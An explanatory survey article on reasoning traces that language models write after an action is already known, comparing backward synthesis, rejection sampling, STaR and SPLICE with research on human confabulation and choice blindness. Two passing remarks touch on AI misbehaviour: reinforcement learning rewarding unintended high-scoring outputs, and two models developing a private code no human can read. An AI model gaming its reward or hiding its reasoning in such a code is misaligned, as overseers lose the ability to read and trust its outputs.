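# Reasoning traces written after the fact: rationalisation, genuine reasoning, and scoring traces by whether they reconstruct the action

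## What a synthesised reasoning trace is and why people make them

A reasoning trace sets out the thinking that leads from a situation to an action. A synthesised trace is one that a language model writes for an action that someone or something else has already taken, when nobody recorded the real thinking. The action might be a judge's question in court, a click in an online shop or a poker program's bet. Because the model is usually given the action, the trace nearly always fits it, but may not describe what caused it.

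*Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026), a Berkeley paper on how to tell better traces from worse ones, gives the example of someone who orders a glass of orange juice in a cafe. "I was feeling thirsty" and "I like orange juice" both fit the order. But thirst is at least as good a reason to ask for water, so it explains why the customer ordered a drink but not why she chose juice. A liking for orange juice explains that choice and makes the alternatives less likely. It also helps an observer predict her choices on other occasions, such as what she will take from a breakfast buffet next week, while knowing only that she was thirsty on Tuesday helps very little.

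None of this makes "I like orange juice" true. She may have felt a cold coming on.

### Notation

Zhu and colleagues write $c$ for the context, meaning everything the actor faced, and $a^*$ for the action that observers saw the actor take. The reasoning that really led from one to the other is $r^*$, which nobody saw. A trace that a model writes to fill the gap is $\hat{r}$, pronounced "r-hat". The asterisk marks what belongs to the real actor and the hat marks a model's guess. So the real order of events is

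$$c \to r^* \to a^*$$

while the usual way of writing a trace runs

$$(c, a^*) \to \hat{r}.$$

Most of the trouble comes from this difference in inputs. Zhu and colleagues reserve "reasoning" for the process that prompted the action, and call an explanation that starts from the action a "rationalisation". Many traces are consistent with the same context and action, so the pair alone doesn't determine which one is $r^*$.

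Two models do the work. The reasoning model, $M_r$, writes the trace. The action model, $M_a$, predicts an action from a context, with or without a trace to help it. (Elsewhere in the field "reasoning model" usually means a model trained to think at length before it answers. Here it only means the one that writes $\hat{r}$.)

In the Berkeley group's data, $c$ might be the transcript of a US Supreme Court hearing up to a certain moment, and $a^*$ what Justice Antonin Scalia said next. The group collected roughly 4,000 past turns for each of eight people, including Scalia, the British prime ministers Tony Blair and David Cameron, and two anonymous Reddit users. They don't have $r^*$ for any of those turns.

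### Some terms from machine learning

A prompt is the text given to a language model. It can hold instructions, background and worked examples, and the model's output continues from it. Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the model itself. Developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, adjusting its internal numbers so that text like the examples becomes more probable. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on shopping sessions in which every action came with a synthesised trace. The trained models then wrote a reason before each action they predicted.

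Fine-tuning of this kind needs examples of the right output, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to score outputs. The model makes several attempts, a scoring rule gives each one a number, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The result is only as good as the scoring rule, because training favours anything that scores well, including outputs the developers didn't intend.

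Retrieval involves no training of the main model. Given a new situation, a search program finds similar stored examples and pastes them into the prompt. Zhu and colleagues paste in eight past situations, each with a trace and what the person really said, and then ask the action model for that person's next reply. This is one of the main places where a synthesised trace might help, because the examples already show the model what the person did, and the trace is supposed to add something about why.

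The prediction then has to be scored. When the action is a click, a program can check whether the model predicted the same click. When the action is a spoken reply, exact matching doesn't work, because two replies can make the same point in almost entirely different words. Researchers therefore prompt another language model to act as judge. The judge in *Recon* compares the predicted reply with the real one on style, intent and values, then gives an overall verdict. Such judges are cheap and fast but make mistakes, so Zhu and colleagues also had two human raters review a sample of 100 comparisons.

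### Simulating a particular person

Much of the demand for synthesised reasoning traces comes from people who want to know what somebody would do without asking them. In July 2026 the Palo Alto start-up Simile raised $200 million to build what it calls "agentic twins" of real consumers, which the pharmacy chain CVS had already used, 400,000 of them, to work out how to get patients to take their medicine (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*). The polling company Gallup is testing Simile's method. About 1,000 members of its panel sat for in-depth interviews, and the agents built from those interviews are meant to predict how people would answer new questions (Marlar and Ritter, *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*). Gallup intends to keep the simulated answers out of its published population estimates.

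Other researchers simulate users to test AI assistants, which do better with tidy, cooperative testers than with real people. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on coding and mathematics conversations with simulated users. Its success rate was 74.6% when an assistant model played the user, and fell to 57.4% when a model trained to write like real users took over the role. To train that model, the researchers had a language model read each real conversation and write down the user's goal. This resembles a synthesised trace but is simpler, since it records one overall goal per conversation and no step-by-step thinking.

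Gallup can interview its panel, but most records of behaviour come without interviews. The shopping dataset that Lu and colleagues built from Amazon traffic holds 230,965 actions by 3,526 users, with no reasons attached, so they had a language model write a reason for each action. If a shopper looking at a page of clothes clicks the filter for four stars and up, the trace might be that the shopper wants something comfortable and is therefore looking for high ratings. Collecting real reasons is possible but slow. OPeRA, a smaller shopping dataset on which Lu and colleagues repeated their experiments, has 604 reasons written by people for 28,904 recorded steps, or about one for every 48.

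Researchers have since applied the practice to larger records. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *PsyMemBehav*, took 5.57 million comments, likes and reposts by 5,862 people on Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter, and had a "teacher" model (one whose outputs are used to train another) supply the missing thinking. Joshi, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds*, did the same for answers to opinion surveys and for film ratings. They hope that the reason behind one answer will shed light on others. Suppose someone says in a survey that they are not very focused on their professional life right now. If the reason is that family comes first, that reason bears on many more of the survey's other questions than the answer alone does.

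Most people who make these traces don't claim to have recovered anybody's thoughts. Zhang and colleagues write that they do not treat a reason produced after the behaviour as "ground-truth cognition". Joshi and colleagues concede that their traces may not reflect the true reasoning, though they think a model trained on many human explanations may pick up real regularities in how people reason. Lu and colleagues say most plainly that their purpose is better prediction, not copying the shopper's actual thinking. Yet their paper concludes that simulation should model "why" people act as well as what they do. The traces can't show why people acted. They give a reason that would fit the action, and the fit may be close or poor.

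### Learning from experts that give no reasons

The other use is training models to reason well, for which developers need written reasoning. Some of the best decision-makers, such as game solvers, planning programs and theorem provers, don't write down any reasoning. *LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls them silent experts. A poker solver can produce near-optimal play for every hand in a small game without explaining any of it. Good poker requires mixing, so the solver's action $a^*$ can be a set of probabilities, such as mostly folding with an occasional call. If a language model could write the right reasoning to connect each hand to its action, other models might learn from it how to play hands that weren't in the solver's examples.

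Robotics has a similar gap, since a recorded demonstration contains what the robot saw and how it moved but no reasoning. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (Ganai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a circular problem in filling it. Developers want thoughts that will help train a robot to move well, but they cannot tell which thoughts help until they have such a robot. Language models can produce any amount of commentary on a scene, such as the objects in view, the plan and the next sub-task, but much of it is irrelevant to the movement.

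Developers of agents that operate a computer through its screen write traces for the same purpose. *CUA-Suite* (2026), a collection of recorded human computer work, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write four texts for each step, including a chain of thought connecting the goal of the task to the action the human took. *Learn from Move* (2026) uses a script instead of a human. Its hand-written rules move the cursor, check what appears and choose the next move, and afterwards a teacher model adds a short rationale to each move without altering the sequence. This case is unusually clear because $r^*$ is not hidden. A rule in a program produced each move, and the teacher model later wrote a first-person story about it.

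That may be fine, since a model trained on the stories could still learn to use a computer well, and whoever trained it may care only about that. But it means a trace can be good in one sense and not in another.

### Plausible, predictive, faithful

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines a plausible explanation as one that seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is accurate, so readers alone can judge whether a trace is plausible. For *OmniSimulator* (2026), a system that imitates users of a short-video platform, three annotators rated 200 synthesised traces for logical consistency, completeness and relevance to the observed behaviour, and a majority of them accepted 92% of the traces. The annotators could not know what the users had been thinking, so that figure measures only plausibility.

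A trace is predictive if it makes the action easier to recover. If someone who wasn't at the cafe is given a description of it and the trace "I like orange juice", they will probably guess the customer's order correctly. If the trace is "I was feeling thirsty" instead, they will probably guess water. *Recon* scores traces on how predictive they are.

A trace is faithful if it describes what actually produced the action. The term comes from research on models that explain their own answers. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer, and they treat the correctness of the steps as a separate question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also separates the two, since a model can faithfully describe the reasoning that led it to a wrong answer. Synthesised traces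 are harder to make faithful because the writer and the actor are different. A model explaining Tony Blair's answer, unlike one explaining its own, had no part in producing it and has to guess.

A trace can easily have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose the customer doesn't much like orange juice and asked for it because the friend ahead of her in the queue had just done so. "I like orange juice" is then plausible and predictive, but false. "I'll have the same as my friend" is plausible and faithful, but it doesn't help anyone work out that she ordered juice if the record of the scene leaves out what her friend ordered. Records often omit such details. For example, the social-media logs that Zhang and colleagues used show what people responded to but not what they saw and ignored.

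A trace could even be predictive without being readable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) considers a pair of models, one that describes a third model's internal state in words and one that rebuilds the state from those words. In principle, the pair could develop a private code that gives every word a new meaning, which the second model decodes perfectly but no human can follow.

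Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to check. Nwadike and colleagues propose testing a model's own reasoning by changing a step that should matter and seeing whether the answer changes. Nobody can run that test on the customer, because she ordered her juice before the trace existed.

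## Ways of writing a trace for an action already taken

Methods for writing a trace differ mainly in how much of the record the model is given before it starts. In the most common method, it is given the whole record, including what the customer in the cafe ordered.

### Backward synthesis

Backward synthesis gives the reasoning model both the context and the action and asks for the thinking in between. Zhu and colleagues use it as the baseline for their own method and print their prompt in full. For the court data, the prompt first tells the model that it is a Supreme Court justice and has to reconstruct its own thoughts during an oral argument. It then gives the transcript so far, cut to 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The transcript labels the justice's earlier remarks "I" instead of using a name, to reduce any bias from the model seeing who is speaking. The prompt then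 gives what the justice actually said next.

According to the rest of the prompt, the model should write in the first person and present tense. The trace should start with immediate reactions, bring in beliefs and values as they become relevant, and end with an intention about what to say, why and how. It must never quote or allude to the reply, and it has to read "as if the response has not been written yet".

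The instructions change how the trace sounds, but the model has still read the response. If the justice in the trace hesitates between two questions and settles on the second, the hesitation is only stylistic, because the model knew which question the justice had asked before it began writing. Knowing the response doesn't guarantee understanding it, either. In an example that Zhu and colleagues give from Prime Minister's Questions, the session in which British MPs question the prime minister, backward synthesis produced a defensive rationale when the prime minister was actually attacking the opposition.

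Lu and colleagues used the same method on their shopping data. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each page, the shopper's action on it, and examples of real customers thinking aloud while shopping, and had it write a reason for each step. The model read a simplified version of the page's code, without the pictures, so a shopper who clicked on a jacket because of its photograph will have some other reason in the data. The prompt defines "terminate", the action of closing the browser window, as meaning that the shopper found nothing they wanted. Of the 31,865 sessions, 27,433 (86%) ended with this action. Some of those shoppers probably left for other reasons, such as to compare prices or because they were interrupted.

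Even so, fine-tuning with the traces raised next-action accuracy for four of the six small models that Lu and colleagues tried, and lowered it for the other two. The best model improved only from 16.7% to 17.3%.

Hindsight can also cover a whole conversation rather than a single action. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o write the goals for their user simulator from complete conversations, so someone who first asked about flights and only later decided to take the train may have "plan a train journey" as a goal from the first message. They kept the goals vague because the simulator just repeated fully detailed ones, though researchers couldn't steer it towards a task without any goal.

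The vague goals made real users' messages much easier to predict. On conversations from a dataset the simulator hadn't trained on, giving it the goal cut its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, from 14.92 to 7.42. But GPT-4o wrote those goals by reading the same conversations, so some of the drop must come from information the goals contained about the messages.

### Psychological scaffolds

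Joshi and colleagues also work backwards, but they give the model a theory of human behaviour, which they call a scaffold, to base the reason on. GPT-4 sees a person's demographic details, eight of their survey answers, and the answer it has to explain. One prompt sets no constraints on the explanation, and another asks for a relevant life experience. The other three require an explanation based on the "Big Five" personality traits, a standard list of ten basic human values, or "primal world beliefs", which are general views about whether the world is safe, interesting and purposeful.

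The effect is clearest in one survey answer, in which an older man said he was somewhat dissatisfied with his job. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4 attributed this to a feeling that he could have achieved more, frustration with paperwork, too little social contact, a lack of autonomy, or boredom with routine. All five explanations fit the answer, and nothing in it favours one over the others.

The prompt about life experience asks for the most invention, because it tells the model to fill in details such as a university or a food. One woman under 30 had said she was somewhat concerned about climate change harming her personally. Her demographic details listed a postgraduate education, and GPT-4 gave her a degree in environmental sciences and a love of hiking.

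Whether or not the reasons were invented, they improved GPT-4's predictions of the same people's other survey answers. With only demographic details and earlier answers, GPT-4 was right 49.6% of the time. Adding free-form reasons raised this to 53.7%, and the best scaffold, primal world beliefs, raised it to 54.4%, so most of the gain came from adding reasons at all, not from the psychological scaffold. For film ratings, free-form reasons lowered accuracy from 34.8% to 24.8%, while reasons based on the ten values raised it to 39.9%.

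In a smaller test with 100 new participants, accuracy was 41.4% with every scaffold's reasons in the prompt and 46.7% with primal world beliefs alone. Combining the reasons should have helped if each scaffold had captured part of the truth about a person. Joshi and colleagues attribute the drop to noise, but the five scaffolds' reasons may also contradict each other. The participants had also written their own reasons, which a model would have had little chance of guessing. One thought modern medicine was worth its cost because a heart valve operation had given the radio host Garrison Keillor another twenty years of entertaining people. The model attributed the same answer to a belief in a safe, cooperative world.

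### Forward generation with rejection

Forward generation prevents hindsight by hiding the action from the model. The model reads only the context, reasons, and chooses an action. In a step called rejection sampling, the researchers then compare its choice with the action actually taken and discard the trace if the two differ.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, used this method on records of people choosing between two chatbot answers. Given the person's question and both answers, a model explains which answer the person might prefer and why, then predicts the choice. They discard the explanation if the prediction is wrong. At this stage the model has no other information about the person, and they call its reasoning pure speculation.

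The cost depends on $p$, the probability that one attempt matches the real action. If attempts are independent, the average number needed for a first match is

$$\frac{1}{p},$$

and the chance of at least one match in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$. Blind guessing between two answers gives $p = 0.5$. The Llama models that Ryan and colleagues tested, without any information about the user, were right between 52% and 57% of the time, so fewer than two attempts were enough on average.

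| Chance that one attempt matches | Average attempts needed | Chance of a match within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (two options) | 2 | 99.9% |
| 0.2 (five options) | 5 | 89% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.001% |

Free text belongs at the bottom of the table. Tony Blair's replies in the Berkeley data average 106 words, and hardly any attempt would reproduce one exactly. Counting a paraphrase as a match helps less than one might think. Suppose a reply involves ten choices, such as whether to concede a point, which figure to cite and whom to blame, and that the model gets each right one time in four. The chance of getting all ten right is $0.25^{10}$, or about one in a million. A looser standard would bring the number of attempts down, but only by accepting traces that lead to a reply Blair didn't give. Zhu and colleagues conclude that rejection sampling is infeasible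 for conversation. (They also tried training a model by reinforcement learning to reach the real reply from the context alone, which did worse than backward synthesis.)

With two options, the problem is the opposite, because a trace can survive by luck. If one explanation in five identifies the person's real reason and so leads to the right prediction, and the other four do no better than a coin toss, then out of 100 traces, 20 survive because they give the real reason and another 40 survive by chance. Two-thirds of the survivors therefore give the wrong reason.

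Ryan and colleagues therefore apply a second filter. They run the procedure ten times on random subsets of a person's choices and keep the batch of explanations that best predicts the person's other choices. A model then writes a description of the person from that batch. To check these descriptions, they used a dataset whose participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot. For the largest model, an automated judge found a strong match between the description and the person's own statement 56% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for statements by random other people. So the descriptions contain something true about their subjects, though the margin is small. The method works only where someone has recorded a choice between two options.

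### Showing the answer after a failed attempt

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, combined the forward and backward methods for questions with known answers. The model first writes out its reasoning for each question, and they keep the attempts that end in the right answer. Where it fails, they mark the right answer in the prompt and ask again. For example, when the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, the second prompt marks "grocery cart" as "CORRECT". They train the model on all the reasoning that reached the right answer, then use the improved model to write the next batch.

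Without the marked answers, the loop eventually stalls because the model has nothing to learn from on questions it can't yet solve. Zelikman and colleagues delete the mark before training so that the example looks as though the model reached the answer without help. The wording of the Berkeley prompt includes the same pretence.

Their model had six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and scored 72.5% on a test of everyday knowledge, about level with the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned model thirty times its size. Both models are long out of date, but the method is still a standard baseline. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses it, notes that the method often makes calibration much worse, meaning that the model's confidence becomes a worse guide to whether it is right. This may be because every training example ends in a correct answer.

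STaR's filter checks only the final answer, so it keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. Zelikman and colleagues warn that this happens often with two-way decisions, where a random guess is right half the time.

### Giving the answer away a little at a time

A model that has the whole answer has little left to work out. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) describes SPLICE, a method for competition mathematics that reveals only as much of the solution as the model needs. It uses three models. A "demonstrator" that is good at long reasoning works on the problem without seeing the solution. A stronger "tutor" has a human-written solution, which it has divided into steps. A small "student" model then trains on the finished traces.

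When the demonstrator finishes an attempt, the tutor checks it. If the attempt fails, the tutor finds the last useful paragraph, and the program deletes everything after it. The tutor writes a hint towards the first missing step, rewords it in the demonstrator's style and adds it to the end of the trace, and the demonstrator continues from there. Hints have five levels. The lowest names the next goal in one line, the middle one suggests a method, and the highest carries out the step the demonstrator is stuck on. The level goes up when an attempt makes no progress and down when it does.

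Getting the demonstrator to follow the hints was hard. In early runs it would stop reasoning at once, or start the next paragraph with "Wait" or "But" and return to its earlier idea. Mahdavi and colleagues eventually blocked such words, and the signal that ends the reasoning, for 200 tokens after each hint.

They ran this on 2,500 problems and got acceptable traces for 2,130, of which the demonstrator had solved 768 without help. They then trained copies of the same student on different sets of traces and compared the results on AIME, an American school competition with numerical answers, and on olympiad proofs marked from 0 to 7.

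| Training traces | Number | AIME accuracy | Mean proof mark | Proofs marked 6 or above, of 1,440 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unaided attempts, right or wrong | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| Unaided and correct only | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| SPLICE, with damaged traces removed | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |

SPLICE gained 4.6 points on AIME over the unaided correct traces. It also gained 0.11 in mean proof mark, but the 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.23, so that gain could be chance. (Leaving the damaged traces in gave a clearer gain, 0.17, but fewer proofs with high marks.) The SPLICE set is more than twice as large as the unaided set, which probably accounts for part of the difference. Mahdavi and colleagues say the smaller set can't grow because it already covers every problem the demonstrator solved alone. But they seem to have counted one unaided attempt per problem, and a problem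 the demonstrator solves one time in five would usually yield a correct trace within ten attempts. The fairest comparison would have allowed the demonstrator more than one unaided attempt at each problem.

The SPLICE-trained student wrote passages resembling the tutor's hints in 30.5% of its proof attempts, although it had no tutor or solution to draw on. Attempts with such passages scored about half a point higher overall, but most of that advantage disappeared when Mahdavi and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem.

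### Why hindsight does less harm in mathematics

A mathematical trace is usually meant to get from the problem to the answer by sound steps, and whether the steps are sound doesn't depend on what the writer knew beforehand. Someone who reads the answer at the back of the book can still work out a valid proof. Zhu and colleagues make this point when they contrast conversation with what they call logic-heavy tasks, where a rationalisation can still be a sound chain from context to answer.

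This holds only if somebody checks the steps. A model that knows the answer is 42 can write a few confident lines and finish with 42, and a filter that checks only final answers will accept them. Mahdavi and colleagues start from this problem, so their tutor compares the written solution with a reference step by step. STaR's everyday questions are a doubtful case. For the question about grapes, the rationale is that the answer should be the place where groceries go before checking out, and that a grocery cart makes the most sense. This is true but mostly repeats the question, and there is no proof to check.

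In conversation, a checker can test only whether the trace fits what the person said, and all five explanations of the dissatisfied worker would pass. The aim also differs from that of proving a theorem, where any valid proof will do. A trace of Blair's thinking is meant to describe what Blair actually thought, so a trace that gives sensible reasons for the same reply may still be wrong.

Mathematics loses its advantage when the question is about a particular person. If a pupil writes that 7 × 8 = 54, a teacher may want to know how the pupil got that answer. The pupil may have mixed it up with 6 × 9, slipped while counting up in sevens, or copied from a neighbour. A model that knows the pupil wrote 54 can produce any of these accounts, and a correct derivation of 56 doesn't help choose between them.

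## When an explanation given afterwards is the cause

One of the accounts of why the pupil wrote 7 × 8 = 54 may be true. If the pupil did confuse it with 6 × 9, a model that guesses this from the exercise book has the right explanation, even though it started from the pupil's answer. Accident investigators also start from the outcome, and their reports can still be correct. A post-hoc rationalisation can therefore be faithful, but it is difficult to find out whether it is.

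### Having a reason and acting for it

The philosopher Donald Davidson distinguished having a reason for an action from acting for that reason in a 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). On his account, a reason consists of an attitude in favour of some kind of action and a belief that this particular action is of that kind. The customer in the cafe wants something sweet and believes that orange juice is sweet. But someone can have a reason for an action and do it for a different reason. His example is a man who exercises, wants to lose weight and thinks exercise will make him lose it. All of this could be true even if he exercises only to please a friend. To explain an action by a reason, we have to be able to say that the person acted "because" of it, and Davidson argues that "because" has its ordinary meaning here, that the reason caused the action.

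(His term for any explanation that gives someone's reason is "rationalization", with no hint that anyone made it up. So his thesis that rationalisations are causal explanations doesn't cover rationalisations in the sense that Zhu and colleagues use.)

Suppose the customer has three reasons to order orange juice: she likes it, she feels a cold coming on and thinks vitamin C will help, and she has just heard her friend order one. If she was about to ask for tea, as she does every morning, and changed her mind on hearing her friend, then "I like orange juice" is true but is the wrong explanation of her order. A synthesised trace can also give the wrong explanation even when every sentence in it is true.

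Davidson was arguing against philosophers who thought that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a pattern that makes sense of it, without causing it. One of their examples was a driver who raises an arm near a turning, which makes sense once we learn that drivers signal this way. Davidson replied that the driver may have known about signalling and still raised the arm for another reason, such as to wave to somebody. Most synthesised traces fit an action into a pattern of this kind, which may be why readers find them convincing.

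He also concedes that causing the action isn't quite enough. If the customer means to ask for tea but is thinking so fondly of orange juice that she asks for juice by mistake, her liking for juice caused the order, but she didn't order juice for that reason.

He also points out that we can be certain a rock broke a window without being able to predict which blows will break which windows. He doubts that anyone could refine our rough generalisations about reasons into reliable predictions, because what looks afterwards like *the* reason was often one consideration among many at the time. If he is right, a trace can give the true cause and still leave the action hard to predict, which matters for any attempt to judge traces by prediction.

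### How well people explain their own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed the evidence on whether people can say what influenced them, and reported some small experiments. In one, interviewers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewers suggested it.

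In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Across eight such cues, learning the pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that their mothers used Tide, or that they liked the box. Some of these explanations were probably right. If 10% would have said Tide anyway, the cue accounts for only about half of the Tide answers, and we can't tell which ones.

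Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions by asking themselves what would usually cause behaviour like theirs. Their best evidence is an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows in which women read a job application. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who hadn't seen the application guessed how such details would affect somebody. The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

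| Rating | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, where everybody knows that grades count, and the observers were just as accurate (0.98). On the other three ratings, the readers did no better than chance, and the observers made much the same errors. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Critics later reanalysed the experiment with different statistical tests and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking, so the original figures are weaker evidence against self-knowledge than they appear.

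A language model writing a trace for someone's action is in the same position as the observers. Its training text contains plenty about why people might like a job applicant or order juice, but nothing about what this person was thinking. If Nisbett and Wilson are right about observers, the model's traces should be accurate when the real cause is the one most people would expect, and unreliable otherwise.

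The stocking result is harder to interpret. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of it misunderstand what introspection is supposed to be about. A pair may have looked better made because it was on the right, and the shopper may have chosen it because it looked better made. Her answer would then correctly give her reason but leave out what caused it. Nisbett and Wilson concede that the factor they varied may have been only one of several causes, and that people may have been right that another mattered more. They also admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

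### Defending a choice one didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify some individual false reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand the person the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when swaps they reported only afterwards are included.

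Some of the reasons fitted only the face people had not picked. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman praised her dark hair, which can't have been why they picked her. Other reasons fitted only the face they had picked, such as a remark about the woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn. Those people were apparently still reporting their real reason.

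Three raters, who didn't know which reasons followed a swap, scored them for emotion, detail and certainty. They found no difference between reasons for real choices and reasons for swapped ones. Johansson and colleagues remark that, on a radical reading, this casts suspicion on the ordinary reasons too. At the least, people can give vivid and confident reasons for choices they never made, which is a warning to anyone who judges synthesised traces by reading them. Hall et al. (2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea in *Magic at the Marketplace*. People caught no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the experimenters swapped cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit.

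Later work suggests that many people notice the swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), researchers in Tübingen ran a computer version of the experiment in which 41 people each saw colour photographs with eight swaps. Participants objected at the time to 56% of the swaps. Afterwards, looking at a sheet of all the pairs, they picked out 83% of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils also widened at swapped pictures, a sign of surprise, whether or not they spoke up. Ten people never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

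When the photographs showed faces instead of varied scenes, a second group of 23 people later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. So silent noticing probably explains less of the original result than of the computer version, and the Tübingen researchers didn't test a card trick. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that people report the swap more often when the experimenter seems less reliable, which suggests that trust or politeness keeps some of them quiet. But in the online experiment reported in *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, people still accepted choices that weren't theirs after being told to look out for false ones.

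If people noticed that the picture wasn't the one they had picked, they weren't blind to their own choices, but the reasons they gave are no better as explanations. Eight of the ten Tübingen participants who never objected said afterwards that they had given reasons for the picture on the screen knowing that they hadn't picked it, which is very close to backward synthesis.

### When people do know

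Psychologists who have people think aloud try to avoid this problem by asking for thoughts during the task instead of reasons afterwards. They argue that someone who says "too far from the station" while looking at a flat is only voicing what is already in mind, whereas asking "why did you reject it?" prompts them to come up with a theory. The method can't pick up influences that never reach attention, and the position of the stockings may have been one of these. Nisbett and Wilson questioned people seconds or minutes afterwards, and they accept that their studies don't rule out accurate reports from people who are interrupted mid-thought or trained to pay attention.

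People can also accurately report afterwards how they made a choice. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. The homes had nine features that varied from choice to choice, such as size and nearby traffic. Participants then said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared their answers with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films.

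About half of the people choosing homes had used only one feature, which makes the question easy. Without them, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices and stood to earn money for guessing well, which is evidence of self-knowledge by Nisbett and Wilson's standard. People were much less accurate about the method they had used to combine the features, such as looking only at the most important one. Morris and colleagues think earlier researchers underrated people's self-knowledge partly because they assumed everyone weighs up all the features, which only 40% of these participants did.

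The stocking study and the housing study don't really conflict. In the housing study, the possible causes were labelled on the screen, and all were sensible things to care about in a home. The position of a pair of stockings on a table is not a sensible reason to prefer that pair, so it wouldn't occur to anyone as an explanation.

### Many reasons fit one action

When nobody can ask the actor, the observer has only the context and the action. Suppose a rule $f$ describes how this person gets from a situation and a line of thought to an action, so that

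$$a^* = f(c, r^*).$$

Every trace $r$ for which $f(c, r) = a^*$ fits the record as well as $r^*$ does, so the record can't determine which trace is correct. This is the identification problem. The observer also doesn't know $f$, which can differ between people. For most people, "I was feeling thirsty" is a poor explanation for choosing orange juice, but it is a good one for somebody who always drinks juice when thirsty.

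Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have the same problem in a more exact form. They try to work out what someone wants by looking for a reward that would make the person's behaviour the best choice. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every action equally good, including the one the person took. Researchers can rule this out by requiring the observed behaviour to beat the alternatives by a clear margin, but that requirement is an assumption they add, not something they learn from the behaviour.

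The problem gets worse if the person may be bad at getting what they want. Someone who loses at chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or may have lost on purpose. The customer's order has at least three such explanations.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she orders |
|---|---|---|
| Orange juice above all | Takes what she wants most | Orange juice |
| Anything but orange juice | Takes what she wants least | Orange juice |
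| Nothing in particular | Repeats her usual order whatever she wants | Orange juice |

If each explanation predicts the same order every time, watching her for ten years won't show which is right. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle it either, because "takes what she wants least" is hardly more complicated than "takes what she wants most". Nearly everyone would rightly reject the second row, but only by assuming that people mostly pursue what they want. The third row is a real possibility, because someone who has ordered the same drink for years may no longer be choosing it for any reason she would recognise.

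Further observations help if we also assume that the same reasons operate on different occasions. An observer could see what the customer orders when her friend is away, or whether she takes apple juice when the oranges run out. Evidence about the process also helps, such as whether she looked at the menu or changed her mind halfway through a word. Each of these rules out some traces and makes others less likely. A supposed motive for one of Tony Blair's answers, for example, ought to fit many of his others in the Berkeley data. But if two motives usually occur together, such as defending a policy and defending the minister responsible for it, even all of his answers might not be enough to tell them apart.

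### Changing the reason to see whether the action changes

The most direct way to separate such explanations is to change the supposed reason, keep everything else the same, and see whether the action changes. The test would give the following results for three of the customer's possible reasons if only one of them caused the action.

| Her real reason | Her friend orders tea instead | She has no cold coming on |
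|---|---|---|
| She likes orange juice | Juice | Juice |
| She is copying her friend | Probably something else | Juice |
| She wants vitamin C for the cold | Juice | Probably something else |

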